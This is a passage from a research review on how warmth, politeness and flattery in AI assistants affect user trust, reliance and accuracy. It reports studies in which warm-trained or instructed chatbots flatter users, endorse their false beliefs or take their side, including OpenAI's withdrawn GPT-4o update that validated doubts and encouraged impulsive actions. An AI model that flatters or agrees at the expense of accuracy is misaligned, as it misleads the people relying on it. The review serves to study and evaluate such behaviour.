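Participants in the experiment also saw either a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click before continuing, an optional verification button, or nothing. McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

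Some of that fall probably reflects who clicks, since someone who already doubts a claim about ginger and cancer is more likely to check it. The button that everyone had to click gives better evidence because participants did not choose whether to click it. The weak result for the icon fits with *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies of how people deal with false answers from AI. The review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

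A warning that the assistant can make mistakes would probably not help the tenant much. A link from its answer to the notice clause would make the answer much easier to check, but it would help only if she opened it.

### When politeness helps

A pleasant manner does not always make people accept more errors. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) compared a polite chatbot with a neutral one in a difficult quiz. Both chatbots mixed correct answers with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. People were less likely to accept the polite chatbot's errors.

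According to Blanchard and colleagues, this experiment measured both how well people told right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accepted answers in general, either of which could explain the lower susceptibility. More studies should measure both.

Politeness is also different from warmth. A polite adviser can be distant, and may soften a statement so that it sounds less certain. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed less with a search assistant when it expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). A polite chatbot might have a similar effect if people hear its courtesy as doubt, whereas "Amazing question!" expresses enthusiasm without doubt. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

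A pleasant voice, like pleasant wording, could make people more likely to accept wrong answers. The earlier puzzle experiment with human and robotic voices doesn't settle this, because people can adopt an assistant's terms without accepting its answers.

### Repeated conversations

Most of these experiments involved a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot. People who use an assistant for months have more time to become fond of it, but also more chances to discover its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a short version of this process in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others.

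When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they went along with the consistently right assistant 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as real. Five conversations were therefore not enough for people to discover on their own that an assistant was always wrong.

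The researchers did not vary the assistant's manner, but they analysed what it said in successful conversations. Flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is a correlation, and the assistant may have flattered people more when they already seemed willing to agree. The finding is still a reason to test flattery separately from general friendliness, because a remark like "Amazing question!" is both flattering and friendly.

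The tenant is in the same position as the people without feedback. She would not learn that the notice period was wrong until the landlord asked for two more months' rent. Before then, each pleasant conversation would give her another reason to like the assistant but no new evidence about its accuracy.

### Why the results differ

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes reliance as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A warm tone should matter most when these factors don't clearly favor either relying on the AI or not. Someone who knows the answer, or who stands to lose a lot, has better reasons to ignore the tone.

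Yazan and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why warmth did not change decisions in the flood-barrier study. They argue that warmth mainly has an effect when people are uncertain, and that participants may not have cared about being uncertain when a wrong decision had no personal consequences. However, participants in the question-answering study also had little at stake, earning ten pence for a correct answer. Their average confidence was about seven to eight out of ten, but they reported it after seeing the chatbot's answer and any other sources. Neither study tested whether warmth had more effect on people who felt less certain. A direct test would vary both tone and reward, for example by paying some people ten pence and others ten pounds for a correct answer.

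Another possibility is that AI systems already sound so friendly that extra warmth adds little. This may help explain why the effects are small, since even the neutral version scored above the midpoint of the warmth scale in both studies. But it can't easily explain why the two studies differ, because the gap in warmth between the warm and neutral versions was similar in each (0.88 points in one and 0.92 in the other).

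Emojis don't provide a simple explanation either, because both studies used them. But they may suit some tasks better than others. Yazan and colleagues cite evidence that emoticons make people seem less competent in formal settings, so a smiley that is normal after a trivia answer could make the assistant look unserious in an argument about flood risk.

The assistants also had different purposes. The trivia chatbot answered a question, while the flood-barrier assistant argued for one side. Praise from someone trying to change a person's mind can look like a sales technique. This explanation fits the loss of persuasiveness well, but testing it would require an experiment in which the same warm assistant either gives a neutral answer or argues for one side.

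Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. The main warmth effects in the two studies had p-values of 0.030 and 0.022, and both research teams examined several outcomes or comparisons. Results like these often change when someone repeats the experiment. A larger version of the first study, with a planned test of whether warmth affects right and wrong answers differently, would be more useful than another small study with a new task.

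### How far does a warm tone stand in for rapport?

A friendly manner can make people feel closer to an AI. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people take part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth predicted more trust and a closer relationship with the chatbot, as did cognitive empathy, which roughly means showing an understanding of the other person's point of view. These effects were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice, than for objective ones, so trivia questions may be a poor way to test for them.

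Still, the warmth ratings in the two studies by Yazan's team cover only a small part of rapport. Participants rated whether the answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic, which measures positivity but not mutual attention or coordination. In the question-answering study, almost 60% of participants read a friendly answer but never sent the chatbot a message, so they had no conversation with it to judge.

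Positivity matters more early in a relationship, so a warm tone may be a reasonable substitute for rapport in a first encounter. It is a much worse substitute for what the tenant felt after twenty minutes of conversation. A friendly tone can also fail to produce good feeling, since some participants found the cheerfulness off-putting. Evaluators should therefore ask people how the interaction felt, even when they have randomly varied the tone.

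Such an evaluation could compare how tone affects felt rapport with how it affects acceptance, but it would not isolate the effect of rapport on acceptance. Emojis that make a user feel welcome may also make the assistant seem less competent, and the two effects could cancel out. The researcher would then see more rapport and no change in acceptance, even if rapport did make people more accepting.

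Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies create warmth through empathy and responsiveness instead of greetings and emojis. That would be closer to rapport, but it would make it harder to keep the advice constant. An assistant that responds to the tenant's worry about paying double rent might reread the notice clause and give her a different answer.

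## Are the AIs that people like best also worse advisers?

A considerate assistant may give the tenant better advice because it takes into account what matters to her, or worse advice if the training that made it considerate also made it less likely to contradict her. To find out which, researchers have to let the advice vary and check its quality.

### Five models trained to sound warm

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, five language models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

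The original and warm versions of each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite a common misconception, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

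The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The estimated average increase was 7.43 percentage points. The same results can be described as an average relative increase of 60%. For example, a rise from 12% to 19.4% is 7.4 percentage points, or 62%.

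The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats it. Figures that high must come from particular models and conditions, because the average for each of the four tasks is below 10 points.

The researchers also added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the model or a false belief.

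| What the user added | Extra errors in warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The results for false beliefs are relevant to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the separate analysis that produced them, the gap was still 6.8 points when the user added neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about four points of the 11-point gap reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

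A sycophantic assistant might not have hurt the tenant. If it had agreed with what she believed, it would have confirmed her correct reading of the lease. But if it had told her what she hoped to hear, that she could avoid paying double rent, it might well have said one month.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks:

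- **General ability.** The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** The warm versions wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for this only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Cold training.** The researchers fine-tuned the three largest models on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct and unemotional style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
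- **Prompting.** Telling the same three models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The cold versions are good evidence that tone matters, but they are not a neutral comparison. Training a model to be direct may improve its answers and so hide any damage from the fine-tuning itself. The researchers also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, so each example changed it less.

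In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison by fine-tuning three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the models trained on the original replies and 5.9 for those trained on the warm rewrites. Training on the conversations seems to have caused the loss of accuracy in these models, with no further loss from the warmth.

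This does not overturn the Nature study's results for larger models. All the models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned were about the size of the small Llama. In the Nature study, that Llama was the only model to lose general ability, and it had no cold version. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, which leaves more room to soften a correction. Trivia was the only topic on which both teams asked for free answers, and there the warm versions lost more accuracy than the neutral ones in two of the three small models.

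Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Training on warm answers to these examples barely changed accuracy on trivia and misconceptions. But it lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether they stick, under pressure, to what they otherwise state as true. The scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. Models that learned to match their tone to the topic, for example by being firm when a user pressed for agreement, scored higher on this test than the uniformly warm ones in every case. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since a uniformly warm tone did seem to make the models less honest.

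### The adviser that people preferred

Neither of these studies asked users which model they liked. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) measured both liking and the quality of guidance. Each of 31 participants played an investor with assigned preferences, discussed four companies' shares with an AI adviser, and ranked the shares. They did this once with an "extroverted" adviser and once with a "conscientious" one. The researchers then correlated each ranking with a financial expert's.

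| | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Trust in its competence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 |

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (p = 0.005). Emotional trust in it was also higher, but only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks of an investment, which is a plausible reason for worse decisions.

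The evidence that it led to worse decisions is thin. The paper reports no significance test for the difference between 0.12 and 0.26. With only four shares to rank, a single participant's correlation varies a great deal by chance. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, slightly more than the difference itself.

The instructions also varied in more than friendliness. The extroverted adviser had instructions to be sociable and agreeable but low in conscientiousness, so any carelessness may simply have come from following them. An adviser that was both friendly and conscientious would have been a better test.

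### Liking an AI that takes one's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

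The models often disagreed with the forum, siding with the author about as often as if they had decided by coin toss. We would also need their verdicts on posts whose authors the forum had cleared to know whether they could tell good behaviour from bad or were just inclined to approve. This is the earlier distinction between discrimination and willingness, applied to the AI instead of the user.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People whose chatbot took their side felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were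 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

This experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the comparison was with one that condemned the user. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves or dislike the critic. The experiment also didn't establish who was right in these real conflicts. The two experiments with imagined conflicts are stronger on this point, because participants took the role of someone the forum had blamed. These participants, too, felt more in the right after reading a reply that took their side.

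One of those experiments also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not significantly raise their ratings of the reply's quality. Agreement had large effects on all three. People liked being told they were right, and a cool, formal chatbot could do that as well as a friendly one. An evaluation that measures rapport by the warmth of an AI's wording would miss the effect of agreement.

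The reliance measures described earlier also miss sycophancy, because they count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. Suppose someone is wrong on 30 of 100 questions. Without sycophancy, the AI would correct 24 of these mistakes, but now it corrects 12 and endorses the other 12. The pair gets up to 12 fewer answers right, but the person's measured underreliance and overreliance can stay the same. An evaluator can detect the loss by asking the AI the same questions with and without the person's view and comparing its accuracy.

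### How approval becomes a training target

Developers commonly train models on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of reply that they prefer. In the usual formula, which uses the same function as Riedl and Weidmann's model:

chance that raters prefer reply 1 = logit⁻¹(score of reply 1 − score of reply 2)

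The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. If this preference enters the scores, training can amplify it. For a chatbot that either agrees with a false claim or corrects it, the standard result is:

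odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × g)

Here g is how much higher the agreeing reply scores than the correction, and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot agrees with false claims 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. Then g is about 0.41, and each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chatbot agrees 27% of the time at a β of 1 and 65% of the time at a β of 5, so a mild preference among raters can make agreement its usual response to false claims.

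By the same formula, if raters preferred the correction 60% of the time, a β of 5 would reduce agreement with false claims from 20% to 3%. Training on human preferences therefore does not have to produce sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when a bias among raters makes the reward favour agreement over correctness. It also proposes an adjustment that keeps the trained model as close as possible to the usual result without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before preference training. Any sycophancy the model already had would remain.

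Users are less able than paid raters to reward corrections because, like the tenant, they often judge an answer before they know whether it was right. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes this pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' decision-making, and those users at first rated them positively.

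OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. User approval helped to cause the problem, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it.

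### Do the models of 2026 make the same trade?

The results so far come from older models, most of which researchers had made warm, agreeable or extroverted. Companies have since had time to train against sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A language model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, and another model judged each conversation for sycophancy or for how well the AI acknowledged the user's feelings.

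With ordinary instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke it. Seven of them mishandled the user's feelings in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested this. The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. In a third set of instructions, they told four of the models to be both firm and proportionately warm.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: mishandled feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: mishandled feelings |
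|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Firm and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini both became colder when asked only for accuracy, so warmth and honesty are still in tension, though how much varies a great deal. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra was less than half as sycophantic as Gemini and also handled feelings better. Asking for both warmth and accuracy cut sycophancy by more than half in both models without making them colder.

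These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to be difficult and preferred those on which one particular model had failed. About two-thirds of the sycophantic failures were mild. The researchers also tuned the "firm and warm" instructions by hand to do well on this test, so the benefit might be smaller in new conversations. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show which model people would have liked best.

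Rates appear to be lower in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that new training data on relationship guidance helped halve the rate on that topic between its models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and that other topics improved too. These are the company's own figures and come from an automatic classifier. A drop in sycophancy also does not by itself show that the newer model stayed as warm.

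### Warmth that costs less

Training on Shi and colleagues' closely matched examples can limit the loss of accuracy, though perhaps partly because it adds less warmth. In one test, a language model scored the empathy of replies to people seeking counselling. Warm training on the large set of general conversations raised the three models' scores by 0.81, 0.05 and 0.94 points. With the smaller set of matched examples, two scores rose by only 0.14 and 0.09, and the third fell by 0.39. Other measures of empathy showed more consistent gains, so the result depends on how one measures warmth.

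*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made all its models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a general knowledge test. Its explanation is that a model's internal activity may shift in similar directions when it becomes warmer and when it becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests. If so, training a model to be warmer also makes it more compliant, unless the training separates the two. Before training, the overlap was high in a small Llama model but low in two others.

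The link between personality and sycophancy varies in the same way. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 small open models play characters who varied in agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in one Llama model. In GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters tended to be less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.48).

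Because of this variation, how much people like an AI probably has no fixed relation to how good its advice is. If a developer rewards a model for users' immediate approval, the version people like best will tend to endorse more of their mistakes. If raters check the facts and reward tactful corrections, the version people like best could also give better advice. An evaluator who had measured this relation for GPT-4o in early April 2025 would have had to measure it again by the end of the month, even though the product still had the same name.

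## Do people's own trust and satisfaction predict how well they do with an AI?

The easiest way to find out how someone is getting on with an AI is to ask them. The tenant would have rated the assistant highly for trust and satisfaction straight after her conversation, but the letter she sent was wrong. Many studies have compared such ratings with how much people relied on a system, but fewer have compared them with whether people were right.

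### Trust and reliance

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's reported trust in an automated system and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% (0.15 squared) of the differences between people in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise describe the average correlation as "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that better reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as their use of the system.

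The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from a study of six people that also produced a correlation of −0.16. The average may be slightly too high, because one study reported the size of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one.

Some newer studies found stronger links. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), where people checked facts with an AI's help, trust correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's recommendation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups that used an automated aid to avoid collisions. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no detectable link among 17 military aviators, although those who used the automation more scored better. With so few aviators, the study could easily have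 missed a moderate link.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports even higher figures, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to an AI's answer. But these correlations are across levels of trust, not across people. The study grouped decisions by the trust that users had last reported, from 0 to 10, and calculated how often users switched at each level. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch 20% of the time at a trust of 0, 24% at a trust of 1, and so on up to 60% at 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The correlation across the 11 levels is 1, but across individual decisions it is only 0.26. Trust can therefore have a regular effect on average and still be a weak predictor of what a particular person will do.

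People also rely on AI for reasons other than trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less. The study attributes this to social factors that made an AI easier to approach than a person. If so, a comfortable interaction might increase reliance without increasing trust, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the increase. Because the study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, it can suggest this mechanism but not establish how common it is. Heavy workload also increased reliance among the aviators, making them more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on.

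Trust may be more closely related to how much people check an AI's work than to how often they accept it. Patton separately averaged the eye-tracking studies and found a correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, though this average includes only three correlations. In the fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI more also made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An evaluator worried about errors of omission might therefore learn more from a trust rating than its weak link with reliance suggests.

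### Trust and accuracy

Trust would predict good decisions only if people who trusted the AI more were better at both accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured both in just over 220 dermatologists. Those who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own mistakes (higher relative AI reliance) but also gave up more of their right answers (lower relative self-reliance). The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these rates, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures seem to be the correlations, 0.24 and −0.21, printed as percentages.

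The two correlations are about the same size, so the more trusting dermatologists seem to have been more willing to accept any advice, with no sign that they were better at judging it. As shown earlier, how this willingness affects accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. In the collision task, people who trusted the aid complied with it more, and because the aid was useful, those who complied more kept a safer distance.

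The result reverses when the advice is bad. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or made by AI. They saw guidance that was right only half the time, labelled as coming from either an AI or people. When the guidance was labelled as coming from an AI, participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. Guidance that is right half the time on a two-way choice contains no information, so anyone who follows it more must do worse. The participants with more positive attitudes may have been just as good at judging faces without guidance.

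*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a result that doesn't fit this pattern. In the study, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some also saw explanations of its advice. The explanations raised trust in the AI's competence, and people with more of this trust gave up more right answers for wrong advice. This trust had no comparable link with how often people corrected their own mistakes. If this holds up, people who trust an AI more can be worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as more willing to follow its advice. However, the researchers varied the explanations, not the trust, so something else about the more trusting participants could explain their errors.

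Even when the AI is good, trust is unlikely to predict accuracy well. In the earlier example, the person and the AI disagree on 30 of 100 decisions, and the AI is right in 24 of those and the person in six. Suppose people's rates of switching to the AI's answer have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With Patton's correlation of 0.15, a person one standard deviation more trusting than average would switch three points more often and make about half a correct decision more per 100. With a correlation of 0.6, as in the collision task, they would make about two more.

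### When a chatbot gives the tempting wrong answer

Experiments show how far people will follow a chatbot's confident mistakes. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

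In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

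Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot made mistakes that people often make unaided. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents would count as following the chatbot. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because it shows that people given wrong answers by the chatbot got nearly a third fewer questions right than people without it.

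The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
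|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed its right answers, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed its wrong answers, if consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |

The bonus and feedback made people follow right answers slightly more and wrong answers much less. If we put the last two rows into the earlier formulas, discrimination (d′) rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion (c) changes only from −1.0 to −0.8. People here became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas a warm manner seemed to make people readier to accept any answer. These values aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because participants gave no answer of their own before consulting the chatbot.

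But people with the bonus and feedback were also much better at the puzzles on their own, so they had more right answers that a wrong chatbot could change. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 18.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 11.7 points lower for the others. In both groups, that is a little over a quarter of the answers they would have got right alone. Extra effort seems to have helped people mainly by letting them solve more puzzles on their own. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback did this, because the same people received both.

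People who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow it. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, someone one standard deviation more trusting than average had about a third of the average person's odds of answering correctly. If the average person had a 30% chance, the more trusting person would have about a 13% chance. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people, more trusting participants' accuracy also differed more depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. As in the warm-chatbot experiment, though, the researchers measured trust only afterwards.

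### Doctors and a lost robot

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
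|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups hardly differed when the suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown them working equally well with the AI. But the suggestions did not come from a working product, and radiologists might respond differently to a system they had used for months.

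Doctors can also underuse an accurate AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. This suggests that physicians either consulted the model too little or accepted too few of its correct suggestions. The trial did not test automation bias, since nobody planted wrong answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians' performance improved modestly in a later trial with GPT-4.

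Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (December 2026) reported on a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced. Participants watched a robot lose its way and admit its mistakes. When the virtual building then caught fire, nearly three in five still followed the robot into danger. Hong (2026), in the Korean news site Insight, reports that 59% walked past an emergency exit.

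The result suggests that seeing a machine fail, and hearing it admit the failure, may not be enough to stop people from following it. But the figure isn't a measure of trust. People in a burning building have little time to look for alternatives, and some may have followed the robot while doubting it. Others may have been less cautious because the fire wasn't real. We would also need to compare the figure with results for people who had no robot, since some of them might have missed the exit too.

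### Making trust more useful

People can handle an AI's errors better if they know when to expect them. An AI's confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that showed confidence scores. Accuracy improved by 20% with well-calibrated scores and by 2% with miscalibrated ones. Participants were more likely to accept advice given with high confidence, even when it was wrong.

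Participants' ratings of the AI's usefulness partly reflected how much it helped them. They rated it higher when its confidence scores were well calibrated, which was when it helped them most, but they also rated it higher when the scores were simply high. A developer could therefore improve the ratings either by calibrating the scores better or by raising them, but only better calibration would improve people's decisions.

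Srinivasan and Thomason used trust ratings to decide when people needed help. Each participant answered 30 questions, getting feedback and rating their trust after each one. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. The doctors' trust ratings gave some indication of which error they were about to make. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

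The researchers had the AI add reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. This reduced "inappropriate reliance" by 9% to 38% when trust was low and by 19% to 36% when it was high. Accuracy rose by up to 20%. Inappropriate reliance is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates, so it can reach 200%. If the 38% is in percentage points, as the gains in accuracy suggest, the two rates fell by an average of 19 points.

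Timing seems to have mattered as well as the extra information. Showing supporting reasons on every question helped less and made the doctors' decisions worse. Simply making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced overreliance. These gains apply to disagreements at moments of unusually high or low trust, so the improvement over a whole session was smaller. The method also depends on asking people about their trust after every question, because the researchers could not infer it from features of the interaction alone accurately enough to detect those moments.

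Trust can also change usefully with experience. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Over three sessions with feedback, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy improved. People who adjusted further toward the AI's estimate made smaller errors, but most still gave too much weight to their own first estimate.

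This is good evidence that people can learn from working with an AI, because their estimates improved even before they saw its advice, but it's weaker evidence that they learned when to trust it. If the AI was generally more accurate than they were, moving their estimates toward its advice for every company would have improved their accuracy just as reliably. The summary gives no effect sizes, and much of what the studies report about trust is inferred from how much people relied on the AI.

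### Feeling good and feeling fast

Unlike trust, satisfaction concerns a result the user has already seen, so it might predict performance better. Two well-known experiments from 2025 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether it does.

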